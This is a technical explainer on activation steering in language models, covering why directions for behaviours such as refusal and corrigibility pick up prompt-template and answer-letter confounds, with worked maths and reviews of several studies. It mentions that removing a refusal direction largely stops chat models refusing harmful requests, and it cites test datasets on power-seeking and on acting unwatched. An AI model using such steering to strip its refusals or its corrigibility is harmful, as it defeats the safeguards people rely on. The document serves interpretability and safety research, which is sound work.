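# When steering directions fail to generalise: behaviour directions and artifacts of prompt template or style

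## What a steering direction is and how it is usually checked

A steering direction, or steering vector, is a list of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activations to make a behaviour more or less likely, such as flattery, refusal, or willingness to let developers change the model. This doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the vector restores the original model. Researchers usually find a direction by comparing the model's activations on examples of the behaviour and of its opposite. They usually check it by steering the model on other examples from the same collection.

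Passing that check doesn't guarantee that a direction will change the answers a model writes itself. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built directions for seven behaviours from two-option questions. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, adding the refusal direction raised the average probability of the refusing option from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56. They also removed the options, let the 7-billion-parameter version write its own answers, and had GPT-4 rate those answers for refusal on a ten-point scale. The average rating was 4.60 with the direction subtracted, 4.62 with no steering and 4.62 with the direction added.

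Those figures come from two different models, which weakens the comparison. But in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) reproduced three of the public directions, including refusal, on both models, and also report that multiple-choice scores and written answers can lead to different conclusions. The direction for corrigibility (accepting correction or modification by developers) behaved differently from the one for refusal, moving the average rating from 2.82 to 4.70 in the original free-text test.

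### Activations, logits and the added vector

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers. At each layer the model holds a vector of 4,096 numbers for every token, and these numbers are its activations there. A layer doesn't replace the vector that it receives. It adds to it, as in the formula that Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, give for the last token:

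$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of a small feed-forward network inside the layer, and each $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of one attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. On a two-option question, only the logits of the two answer letters matter. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measure a model's leaning as the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. A difference of 0 means the two letters are equally likely,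 and at a difference of 2 the behaviour's letter has about 88% of their combined probability.

Steering changes the residual stream at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The vector $v$ is the steering direction and the number $\alpha$ is the strength. A negative $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the behaviour. Later layers only add to the running sum, so the sum they all read contains the extra $\alpha v$.

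The formula does not fully specify where to add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token position after the user's prompt, whereas Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token. The same $\alpha$ can also be a small change in one layer and a large one in another, because activations differ in size from layer to layer. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of $\alpha v$ as a fraction of the typical length of $h$ at that layer.

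### Difference in means, step by step

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups the ways to obtain $v$ by method: computing it from contrasting inputs, picking it out of a sparse autoencoder (a network that breaks activations into many candidate features), or training it by gradient descent. Most of the evidence on artifacts concerns directions computed from contrasting inputs, especially with Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues.

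CAA starts from questions with two answers. One corrigibility question is whether the model consents to using more slang, as its developers would like; option (A) is yes and option (B) is no. The researchers turn each question into two texts, which both contain the whole question and both options and differ only in the final letter. One text ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, and the other ends with the opposite letter.

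They then run the model on both texts and record the residual stream at the position of that final letter. For each question they subtract the negative activations from the positive ones, and they average the results over all $N$ questions:

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

Subtracting the activations for one text in a pair from those for the other should cancel whatever the texts share and leave the behaviour. With a single pair, the difference also includes the answer letter, because one text ends in "A" and the other in "B". Tan and colleagues therefore randomise which letter stands for the behaviour, so that the letter contrast should average out over many questions. Panickssery and colleagues could always separate their examples' activations by letter, and from about a third of the way through the layers they could also separate them by behaviour.

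The recipe yields one candidate direction per layer, so researchers have to choose a layer. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of −1 and +1 and took the one with the largest effect, which was layer 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger. They ran this search on the same 50 held-out questions they used to report the effect. Picking the best of 32 layers on the test questions will inflate the measured effect somewhat, though probably not by much here, since the layers next to 13 also did well.

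The steering strength $\alpha$ has to be tuned separately, because steering has no effect if it is too small and the text becomes incoherent if it is too large. Bao and colleagues point out that this search takes a lot of compute, since it requires sampling hundreds of steered responses for each vector. Raj tries strengths from −2 to 2, rules out those that lower the model's scores on three standard capability benchmarks by more than a set amount, and keeps the remaining one with the largest behavioural gain.

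The two-option format is popular because it offers one obvious token to read and can be scored by comparing two logits. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that a free-text answer has no single well-defined token from which to build a direction, and that a model acting as judge can mistake the gibberish of an over-steered model for the target behaviour, such as hallucination. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) nevertheless describes directions fitted on questions followed by full written answers, with the activations read at the last token. Difference in means also beat the alternatives on most datasets in that setting.

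### Function vectors, persona vectors and the refusal direction

Three other constructions come up often, and they differ from CAA in what they contrast.

A function vector is meant to make a model carry out a small task, such as giving the opposite of a word, without any examples in the prompt. Todd and colleagues run the model on prompts whose worked examples have scrambled answers, replace one attention head's output with its average on prompts with correct examples, and measure how much this restores the right answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that help most (ten in GPT-J). *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a simpler method. It takes the average activations on prompts with correct worked examples and subtracts the average activations on prompts with no examples, which look quite different as text.

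To build a persona vector, researchers write system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation) that tell the model to show a trait or its opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) describes a version with five variants of the instruction for each side, in which the model answers 20 questions under each variant. The researchers average the activations over all the tokens of each answer, then subtract the average for one side from the average for the other. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar procedure to 240 traits. These methods compare whole answers that the model has written, including their vocabulary and tone, whereas CAA uses a single letter.

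The refusal direction is the difference between a model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. The requests come from separate datasets and are not paired, so the two sets may differ in length, phrasing or topic. According to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), adding this direction to the activations makes chat models refuse harmless instructions, and removing it largely stops them refusing harmful ones. "Single" may be too strong, since *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The opening example used a different refusal direction, which Panickssery and colleagues fitted on A/B questions.

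### Reading a property is not causing a behaviour

Researchers also use probes to read information from activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that takes an activation vector and returns a score for some property, such as whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly picked positive example scores higher than a randomly picked negative one. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three negatives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1.

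A high AUROC means that a simple classifier can tell the two groups apart from their activations. The model may not use this difference when it produces its answer, and the difference may not be the labelled property. For example, if all the positive examples share a layout that the negatives lack, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the layout. Steering is a stronger test in one respect, because researchers change the activations and observe what the model then does. But an effect on the output doesn't establish which part of the vector caused it.

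A direction's probe score is poor evidence of whether it will steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) studies directions meant to make models admit that a cue in the prompt influenced them, and reports that, across four cues, the steering effect was unrelated to the probe's AUROC. Nadaf found function vectors that steer well even on tasks where applying the model's own output step to the unsteered activations does not recover the right answer at any layer.

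### What the usual split tests

Careful studies divide their data into three parts. They compute the direction on the fitting prompts, choose the layer and strength on the validation prompts, and report results on prompts not used in either step. Tan and colleagues use 40% of each dataset for fitting, 10% for validation and 50% for testing. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) uses 50 test questions and 50 validation questions for each behaviour and leaves the rest for fitting, after removing duplicates and overlaps. Raj splits 458 refusal questions into groups of 275, 92 and 91, and fixes every setting before using the last group.

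This guards against a direction that depends on quirks of the fitting questions, and against a layer and strength that look good only by luck. Raj's results suggest that it works, since gains on validation data predicted gains on held-out data with a rank correlation of 0.945.

All three parts, though, come from one dataset whose questions all follow one template. Every part has the two options, the bracketed letters and the request to pick one, and shuffling the questions doesn't change that. A direction that works only because of that layout will work just as well on the held-out questions, so testing on them will not reveal the problem. Raj's own free-text tests are consistent with this worry, since the frozen settings that did so well on held-out questions carried over only unevenly to free-form answers.

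Stricter splits help with a different problem, which is that near-copies of the prompts used to fit the direction can turn up in the test set. Gao and colleagues, who work with descriptions of behaviour in social settings, prevent this by assigning every example of a given setting and behaviour to the same side of the split. Persona work uses similar splits. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the 20 extraction questions and 20 evaluation questions do not overlap, but both sets follow one prompt schema. Both splits therefore test the direction on new content within the same template.

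### Four kinds of new prompt

Readers therefore learn little from the label "held-out" unless they also know what is new about the prompts. The slang question can be the starting point for an example of each possibility.

| Kind of new prompt | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New content in the old template | The subject of the question | Consent to some other change, with options (A) and (B) |
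| New template | Labels or layout | The slang question with its options marked 1 and 2 |
| New style | Tone, register or length | The slang question in legal prose, with options (A) and (B) |
| New task | What the model has to produce | The slang question with no options, for an answer in the model's own words |

Published work doesn't always make these distinctions in the same way. Nadaf wrote eight prompts for each task and grouped them into four "style categories", but the difference between "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =" is mainly one of layout, so they count as new templates in the sense used here. Tan and colleagues add an instruction to the system prompt or the user's message, asking for more or less of the behaviour, and leave the two-option question unchanged. This is a harder test than new content alone, but the model still answers with a letter, so the test cannot detect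 a direction that acts on letters. Changing the text around a question can matter. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) reports that directions that shifted forced-choice answers had no observable effect once the prompt described a character for the model to play.

The kinds of change also overlap. Removing the options from a question changes both the task and the layout, so we can't tell from the flat refusal ratings in free text which change made the direction fail. Separating them requires changing one thing at a time. Gao and colleagues do this by keeping the question, the direction and the strength fixed and reassigning only the letters, so that steering towards an answer's meaning favours a different option from steering towards its old letter.

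## Theory: why an average difference picks up template and style

A difference in means keeps whatever differs on average between the two sets of prompts, whether or not the researcher wanted it to differ. For example, in image generation, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction computed from captions in which the old people were mostly men. Steering with it changed people's gender along with their age.

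Confounds in text are harder to spot. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) point out that topic, writing style and length can all enter a difference in means. They also skew the topics of a dataset on purpose to show the damage, and add that some imbalance can remain even after researchers deliberately balance their data.

### What the average difference contains

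The derivation needs one assumption, which is that features add. Each feature of a prompt contributes its own fixed vector to the activations, whatever else the prompt contains. The activations for one prompt are then

$$h = h_0 + y\,b + \sum_k c_k\,t_k + \varepsilon$$

The vector $h_0$ is common to all prompts. The label $y$ is 1 for positive prompts and 0 for negative ones. The behaviour component the researcher wants is $b$. Each $c_k$ is 1 if the prompt has confound $k$, such as a two-option layout or a legal tone, and 0 otherwise, and $t_k$ is what that confound adds. Everything else goes into $\varepsilon$, which averages zero in each set.

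Suppose confound $k$ appears in a share $p_k^+$ of the positive prompts and a share $p_k^-$ of the negative ones. The positive average is $h_0 + b + \sum_k p_k^+ t_k$ and the negative average is $h_0 + \sum_k p_k^- t_k$, so their difference is

$$v = b + \sum_k \left(p_k^+ - p_k^-\right) t_k$$

The direction $v$ is the behaviour component plus the sum of the confound components, each multiplied by that confound's imbalance between the two sets. A confound with a long component can dominate $v$ even if its imbalance is modest. For a graded feature such as length, the imbalance is the difference between the average amounts in the two sets, rather than between the shares of examples that have the feature.

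When $v$ is computed from $N$ prompts, it also contains sampling error, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Collecting 100 times as many prompts from the same source cuts that error to a tenth but leaves the imbalance terms unchanged. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) found that vectors for most of the behaviours studied had largely settled by about 100 examples, with cosine similarities above 0.9. This suggests that those vectors had little sampling error, but it doesn't show whether they were free of confounds.

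Features probably don't add exactly, but *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that difference-in-means vectors can be split into parts with distinguishable effects, which is roughly what the formula predicts. One vector for unsafe content contained directions for rejecting a request, and removing those changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

### A worked example

Take a single confound. The behaviour component $b$ has length 1, and the template component is perpendicular to it and has length 3. The template appears in 90% of positive prompts and 10% of negative ones, an imbalance of 0.8. With $t$ as the unit vector along the template component, the recipe gives

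$$v = b + 0.8 \times 3\,t = b + 2.4\,t$$

The length of $v$ is $\sqrt{1 + 5.76} = 2.6$. Its cosine with the behaviour component is $1/2.6$, or 0.385. The template accounts for $5.76/6.76$, or 85%, of its squared length.

Validation prompts with the same mix do not reveal this. One way to check a direction is to measure how far apart the positive and negative prompts lie along it, on average. The table compares $v$ with the pure behaviour direction on three kinds of test set.

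| Template in the test prompts | Gap along $v$ | Gap along $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of positives, 10% of negatives | 2.6 | 1 |
| Equally common in both | 0.385 | 1 |
| 10% of positives, 90% of negatives | −1.83 | 1 |

In the first row, the confounded direction has more than twice the validation gap of the right one, so a researcher who picks directions by validation gap will pick the wrong one. The last figure, $(1 - 5.76)/2.6$, is negative because the template now indicates the opposite class and contributes more than the behaviour does.

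These gaps measure how well $v$ sorts prompts. Steering adds the same $v$ to every prompt, so changing the mix of templates in the test set doesn't by itself reverse the effect. That depends on how later layers respond to each part of $v$. For a small push, the change in a behaviour score $m$ is approximately

$$\Delta m \approx \alpha\left(\nabla m \cdot b + 2.4\,\nabla m \cdot t\right)$$

where $\nabla m \cdot b$ is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along $b$, and likewise for $t$. Suppose that on two-option questions these rates are 0.5 and 1. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ then raises the score by 2.9, of which 2.4 comes from the template part. If moving along $t$ has no effect on free-text answers, steering there raises the score by only 0.5. If moving along $t$ lowers the free-text score by 0.3 per unit, the total is −0.22 and steering backfires.

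A confounded direction can still be useful. The vector $v = b + 2.4t$ contains all of $b$, so adding it pushes towards the behaviour, but it also adds an unwanted push towards the template. Rescaling $v$ to length 1 before adding it makes the behaviour push only 0.385 times as strong as the pure direction would give.

### A confound that changes sign

The last row of the table is realistic. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied true and false statements such as "The city of Beijing is in China", along with their negations. Truth correlated with the log probability that a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model assigned to the text, at 0.85 for the plain statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. The negative correlation makes sense because, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, and "France" makes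 the sentence false.

Directions for plain and negated statements often did not align, and in some cases were opposite. Marks and Tegmark's best guess, given on a companion web page, is that some confound, perhaps the relation "is in the country of", correlates positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the other. They call this "Misalignment from Correlational Inconsistency".

Marks and Tegmark also fitted probes on text that was neither true nor false and differed only in how likely its last word was. These probes did well on some true/false datasets and worse than chance on others, particularly where likely statements tended to be false. When they added this kind of direction to a 13-billion-parameter model's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary, the model's verdict moved 70% of the way to its usual verdict on true statements. A direction fitted on city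 statements and their negations moved it 85% of the way. Likelihood and truth correlate at 0.95 in the Spanish statements, which probably explains why a direction fitted without truth labels did so well there. If they had tested only on those statements, they could easily have mistaken it for a truth direction.

Adding the negations to the fitting data mixes positive and negative imbalances, so they should partly cancel. Probes fitted on statements and their opposites did generalise better. But on the 13-billion-parameter model, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones cut the steering effect on false statements from 71% to 26%, even though the resulting probe was more accurate. Marks and Tegmark found this surprising, and the additive formula doesn't explain it.

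### Balancing the answer letters

A confound drops out of $v$ when its imbalance is zero, regardless of its component's length or angle to $b$. Marks and Tegmark give this as a reason to prefer difference in means to logistic regression, a standard way of training a probe. The direction found by logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction to avoid interference from an overlapping feature, even when that feature is unrelated to the label.

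The answer letters in Contrastive Activation Addition show how the cancellation works. Let $a$ be the difference in activations between having read "A" and having read "B", and let $s_i$ be $+1$ if "A" shows the behaviour on question $i$ and $-1$ if "B" does. Leaving out noise, the difference for one question is $b + s_i a$, and the average is

$$v = b + \bar{s}\,a, \qquad \bar{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

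If "A" is the behaviour's letter on exactly half the questions, $\bar{s}$ is zero and the letter component disappears. If a coin flip decides the letter for each question, $\bar{s}$ is zero only on average. Its standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.1 for 100 questions and 0.05 for 400. If the letter component $a$ is ten times as long as the behaviour component $b$, a typical remainder with 100 questions is as long as $b$. Exact balancing avoids this and takes almost no extra effort. For instance, every question can be used twice, with its letters swapped the second time.

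Both methods correct for a main effect, which is an amount the letter adds equally on every question, but not for an interaction, in which the effect of adding $v$ depends on which letter labels the behaviour's answer. Suppose steering raises the logit of the behaviour's answer, relative to the other answer, by 3 when that answer is "A" and by 1 when it is "B". The average gain of 2 hides this difference. If the gains were 3 and −1, the average would still be positive, at 1, even though steering would make the behaviour's answer less likely on half the questions.

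An interaction like this can survive perfect balancing. Balancing the fitting data ensures that $v$ contains no net difference between having read "A" and having read "B", but it doesn't constrain what later layers do with $v$ during steering, when the model is about to write a letter. They may turn part of it into an extra push towards "A", which helps when "A" is the behaviour's letter and hurts when it isn't. Making "B" more common in the fitting data would only put a letter component back into $v$. Tan and colleagues found this problem in data they had already balanced, and note that simple debiasing of the dataset can't fix it.

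### Many vectors can have the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that even if a direction steers well, that doesn't show it is the behaviour's own direction, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect.

Their argument concerns the Jacobian $J$, a matrix that holds the rate at which each output logit changes with each activation at the steered layer. They assume that the model is smooth enough for this matrix to exist, that prompts vary enough for different levels of a trait to produce distinguishable activations, and that $J$ has rank at least 1, so that steering can do something. They don't assume that the trait is independent of the prompt, so confounds are allowed. For a small push, the logits change by $\alpha J v$. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J v_0 = 0$, then

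$$J(v + v_0) = Jv$$

and $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The argument works only if a non-zero $v_0$ of this kind exists, which the three assumptions don't guarantee. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on $J$ having a low effective rank, which counts only the directions with more than a tiny effect on the logits. For Llama 3.1 8B they take this rank to be 57 out of 4,096 dimensions, so about 71 dimensions have at most a tiny effect for each one that has more. A tiny effect can grow with a strong push or on a different prompt, and the equivalence result covers only small pushes around particular activations.

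Venkatesh and Kurapath's experiments are less convincing than their algebra. In the first version of the paper, they took a direction $v$ for each of formality, politeness and humour in two models, added a random perpendicular vector to each, and scored the generated text by counting telltale words and stylistic features. The scores hardly changed. The average Cohen's $d$, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, was 0.08 for one model and 0.10 for the other, and they treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. But the random vector alone scored between 95.9% and 100.6% as high as $v$, so a scoring method that barely responds to steering would give the same result. They also accept that the visible part of the random vector may change the logits about as strongly as $v$ does. They think those changes are incoherent and average out, which is a different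 explanation from the random vector having no effect.

In a later test on prompts with new topics and genres, $d$ reached about 0.7 for some traits, well above the paper's own cut-off. This result is in tension with the paper's claim that no amount of behavioural data can resolve the ambiguity. The claim holds only for components that have no effect on any prompt, and those can't make steering fail. The components that can make it fail have no effect on the fitting and validation prompts but do have one on new prompts, so testing on new kinds of prompt would reveal them.

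The first version also lists conditions under which a direction would be identifiable. One is data from several contexts in which the spurious correlations change while the trait stays the same. The others are independent components, a sparse direction and consistent geometry across layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath leave testing these conditions to future work.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, prove that their method can recover each concept's direction, up to its length and sign, from pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. The method explains each difference in activations with as few concept changes as possible. The proof assumes that concepts add linearly, that the concepts that vary have linearly independent directions, and that the pairs are varied enough. The main requirement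 for the pairs is that, for every concept, those in which it stays the same must together include changes in all the other concepts. The method can't separate two concepts that always change together.

In the worked example, a researcher who knows which prompts use the template can recover $b$ from the 90/10 data by comparing positive and negative prompts that both use it, or that both lack it. If the template had appeared in every positive prompt and no negative one, the difference would have been $b + 3t$, and the researcher couldn't tell from the data which part came from the template. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't help, but a few positive prompts without the template, or negative prompts with it, would.

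### Local and global linearity

So far $b$ has been one fixed vector. This assumes global linearity, meaning that the same vector changes the behaviour in the same way wherever the activations start. Local linearity is a much weaker assumption, requiring only that a small enough push from any one starting point has an effect proportional to the size of the push. Nearly any smooth network is locally linear, but the best direction can still differ between starting points.

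*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which deals with text-to-image models, makes the relation between the two explicit. It describes a concept as a path $\gamma(z)$ through activation space, where $z$ is the position along the path. Increasing $z$ by $\alpha$ changes the activations by

$$\gamma(z + \alpha) - \gamma(z)$$

On a straight path, $\gamma(z) = c + zw$ and the change is $\alpha w$ from every starting point, which is ordinary steering. On a curved path, the change depends on $z$. If the path is a quarter circle, for example, the straight line between its ends makes an angle of 45 degrees with the path at both ends, so a difference in means between the two ends would have a cosine of only 0.71 with the right local direction at either end.

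The same problem arises if a concept's representation varies with the context. *MetaSteer* (2026) argues that no global vector can then suit every input, so it learns an intervention that depends on the context. *Curveball Steering* (2026) grouped the activations of negative examples into clusters and computed a direction for each. These local directions differed substantially from the global one.

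That finding is compatible with curved representations but doesn't prove them. If the clusters differ in topic or layout, each may have its own imbalance, and the additive formula then predicts that the local directions will differ even though the clusters share the same $b$.

Low agreement between the individual differences and their average is a related warning sign. Braun found that behaviours with low agreement were harder to steer reliably, and attributes this to representations that a straight line approximates badly. But high agreement doesn't rule out a confound, because a confound can itself raise agreement and make the data look cleaner. Suppose every pair differs by $b$ plus perpendicular noise of length 3. A typical difference then has a cosine of about 0.32 with the average. If every pair also differs by the template component of length 3, that cosine rises to about 0.73.

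### Other reasons for failing on new prompts

A direction that works on validation prompts and fails on new ones may not be an artifact at all.

The easiest explanation to check is selection noise, where the chosen layer and strength did well on the validation prompts partly by luck. The effect should then shrink on any fresh prompts, even those with the old template and the old mix of confounds, where an artifact direction would still work. A larger validation set should reduce the drop. An unusual choice of layer can also make a vector look unlike others for the same cue. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, most of the vectors for one cue on Gemma 3 12B had cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with each other across datasets. The exception came from layer 3 and aligned with none of them.

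The strength may instead be wrong for the new prompts, in which case a different strength should restore the behaviour. But restoring it this way doesn't rule out a confounded vector, because $b + 2.4t$ also contains the behaviour component, and a larger multiple of it may restore the behaviour too. The two cases should differ in their side effects, since raising the strength of a confounded vector also adds more of the template.

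Ceiling effects depend on the model's starting logit difference. Raising it from 0 to 2 adds 38 percentage points to the probability of the behaviour's answer, but raising it from 4 to 6 adds less than two. If a ceiling explains the failure, the shift in logits should be about as large as before, and steering away from the behaviour should still work.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that the model has several representations of one behaviour and uses different ones in different templates. Direct evidence for this is mixed. Jacob and Turner (2024) reported perpendicular vectors that worked about equally well, but when *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained three mutually perpendicular vectors for one reasoning task, accuracy fell with each additional vector. Braun compared seven ways of writing the fitting prompts and got vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but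 performed about equally well.

Confounds would produce much the same pattern in Braun's result as seven separate representations would. For example, two vectors fitted on different templates, $b + 2.4t_1$ and $b + 2.4t_2$, have a cosine of $1/6.76$, or 0.15, if $b$, $t_1$ and $t_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors, even though both contain the whole of the same behaviour component $b$. High cosines don't establish that vectors share a behaviour representation either. The chain-of-thought study found cosines of 0.30 to 0.64 between vectors on Qwen 3.5 9B that had no effect on behaviour.

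Refitting the direction is more informative than comparing angles. If a confound caused the failure, a direction fitted on data that balances the templates should work in both the old and new templates. If the model represents the behaviour differently in each template, the balanced direction will be a compromise between the two, and a direction fitted within either template should work better in that template. A researcher can also build a direction from the template alone by holding the behaviour fixed and changing only the layout. If the original effect came mainly from the template, this direction should reproduce most of it.

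## Measurements on multiple-choice questions

An effect that depends on the answer letter can remain after balancing. Tan and colleagues showed how much this matters by measuring the effect on each question separately, whereas earlier work had mostly reported averages. They used 40 datasets on topics such as corrigibility, desire for power, political views, religion and interest in music. Most of the datasets come from a public collection in which a language model wrote 1,000 examples per category.

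The questions come in two forms. In some datasets, each option is a full sentence. In the persona datasets, the model reads a statement, such as one about reaching its goals better by working in secret, and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it would say something like that. The answer that matches the behaviour therefore has both a letter and a word, and Tan and colleagues balanced all four combinations.

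They tried steering at every layer on validation questions and chose layer 13 for Llama 2 7B Chat and layer 21 for Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. When they repeated the search on the datasets that responded worst to steering, the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. A badly chosen layer is therefore unlikely to explain the weak results.

### Steerability as a slope

For each dataset, Tan and colleagues steered at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, in steps of 0.5. At each strength $\alpha$ they recorded $m(\alpha)$, the average logit difference between the behaviour's answer and the other one. They fitted a straight line to the seven points by least squares and called its slope the steerability. The strengths are symmetric around zero and their squares add up to 7, so the slope is

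$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\alpha} \alpha\, m(\alpha)$$

If the seven averages are −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1, the sum is 5.5 and the steerability is 0.79. The logit difference rises by 1 per unit of strength in the middle of the range, but the flat ends lower the overall slope.

At a steerability of 1, each unit of strength multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour over the other answer by about 2.7. But the slope doesn't depend on which answer the model prefers without steering, or how strongly. If the logit difference is −5 without steering, a steerability of 1 raises it to only −3.5 at the highest strength, and the model still strongly prefers the other answer. So a dataset can have respectable steerability even if steering changes few of the model's choices.

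The same calculation works for a single question. If the slope is negative, adding the vector makes the behaviour's answer less likely, and the question is called anti-steerable.

### How much the effect varies between questions

Every dataset had a wide spread of per-question slopes, including negative ones. In datasets with a high median, such as one on accepting a neutral change of goals, the slopes formed one broad cluster around the median. Datasets with a low median more often had two clusters, as in the dataset on preferring small immediate rewards to larger delayed ones. In some datasets one cluster was negative, and in several, almost half the questions were anti-steerable.

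A high share of anti-steerable questions isn't enough to show that a direction is an artifact. Suppose the slopes in two datasets are normally distributed around their averages with a standard deviation of 1. In the first dataset, the average slope is 3 when "A" is the behaviour's letter and −1 when "B" is. In the second, the average slope is 0.2 for both letters. About 42% of questions are anti-steerable in both datasets, even though the first vector has a strong effect that depends on the letter and the second hardly works.

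Splitting the variance in slopes distinguishes the two cases. In the first dataset, the letter accounts for 80% of the variance, because the variance is 4 between the two letter groups and 1 within each group. In the second, the letter accounts for none. Tan and colleagues split the variance in their real datasets the same way, first measuring how much the "A"/"B" labelling explained, then how much more the "Yes"/"No" labelling did. Together, these two features explained much of the variance in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

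### Steerability bias

Tan and colleagues call this dependence on the label "steerability bias". Questions were generally easier to steer when the behaviour's answer was "Yes" than when it was "No", although the size of the difference varied between datasets. Which letter was easier to steer towards depended on the dataset. It was "B" for the neutral-goal dataset and "A" for a dataset on a model's awareness of what it is.

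Steerability bias differs from the tendency of language models to favour one answer position, which raises or lowers a model's logit difference before any steering. Researchers can correct that tendency by adjusting the logits by a fixed amount. This moves the line up or down but doesn't change its slope, so it can't remove steerability bias.

This is good evidence for calling the directions artifacts on individual questions in datasets where the labels explain much of the variance, because the label can decide whether steering helps or hurts. The evidence is weaker for dataset averages. Suppose a question's slope is $b + c$ when "A" is the behaviour's letter and $b - c$ when "B" is, where $c$ is an extra push towards "A". In the first made-up dataset, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 2, so the slopes are 3 and −1. On a test set with equal numbers of each, the letter push cancels and the average slope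 is $b$. A constant push towards a letter therefore can't produce a positive average on balanced questions, however much it scatters the individual results.

Something else must account for $b$. It could be the behaviour or another confound, such as a tendency for the behaviour's answer to be longer or more agreeable. Tan and colleagues suggest that a vector may often fail to correspond to the intended concept and work only where spurious features of the template help it. This fairly describes a dataset where steering works under one labelling and fails under the other, but the claim is too strong for datasets where steering works under every labelling or where the labels explain little of the variance.

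Steering barely changed some behaviours, and for these the evidence supports only the conclusion that steering is unreliable. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons. The datasets may be too small or of poor quality, the model may not represent the behaviour linearly, or researchers may be treating as one behaviour what the model represents as several.

### Changing the instructions

Tan and colleagues also tested the vectors on prompts with an instruction for or against the behaviour in either the system message or the user's message. One pair of instructions told the model either that it believes humans are not watching it or that it believes they are. The baseline prompt had only a standard system message asking for a helpful, honest and concise assistant.

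The researchers tested four combinations of fitting and test prompts. In two, they fitted the vector on baseline prompts and applied it to prompts with a user instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. In the other two, they fitted it on prompts with a system message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and applied it to prompts with a user instruction that did the opposite.

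The ranking of datasets by steerability stayed mostly the same when the prompts changed, with a rank correlation between original and changed prompts of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. Rank correlation compares only orderings, so it would still be 1 if every vector lost half its effect. Average steerability fell under the changed instructions, particularly on Qwen, and some datasets scored far from what would be expected from their original score.

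To measure how much a vector loses, Tan and colleagues use relative steerability. For a vector $v_A$ fitted on prompt version $A$ and applied to version $B$, it is

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

The denominator is the steerability of a vector fitted on version $B$ itself. If the transferred vector has a slope of 0.6 and the one fitted on $B$ has a slope of 0.8, the relative steerability is 0.75. Tan and colleagues first rescaled each dataset's vectors to the length of that dataset's baseline vector, since a longer vector would otherwise look better at the same strength. They also left out cases with a baseline steerability below 0.25, because the ratio would be mostly noise.

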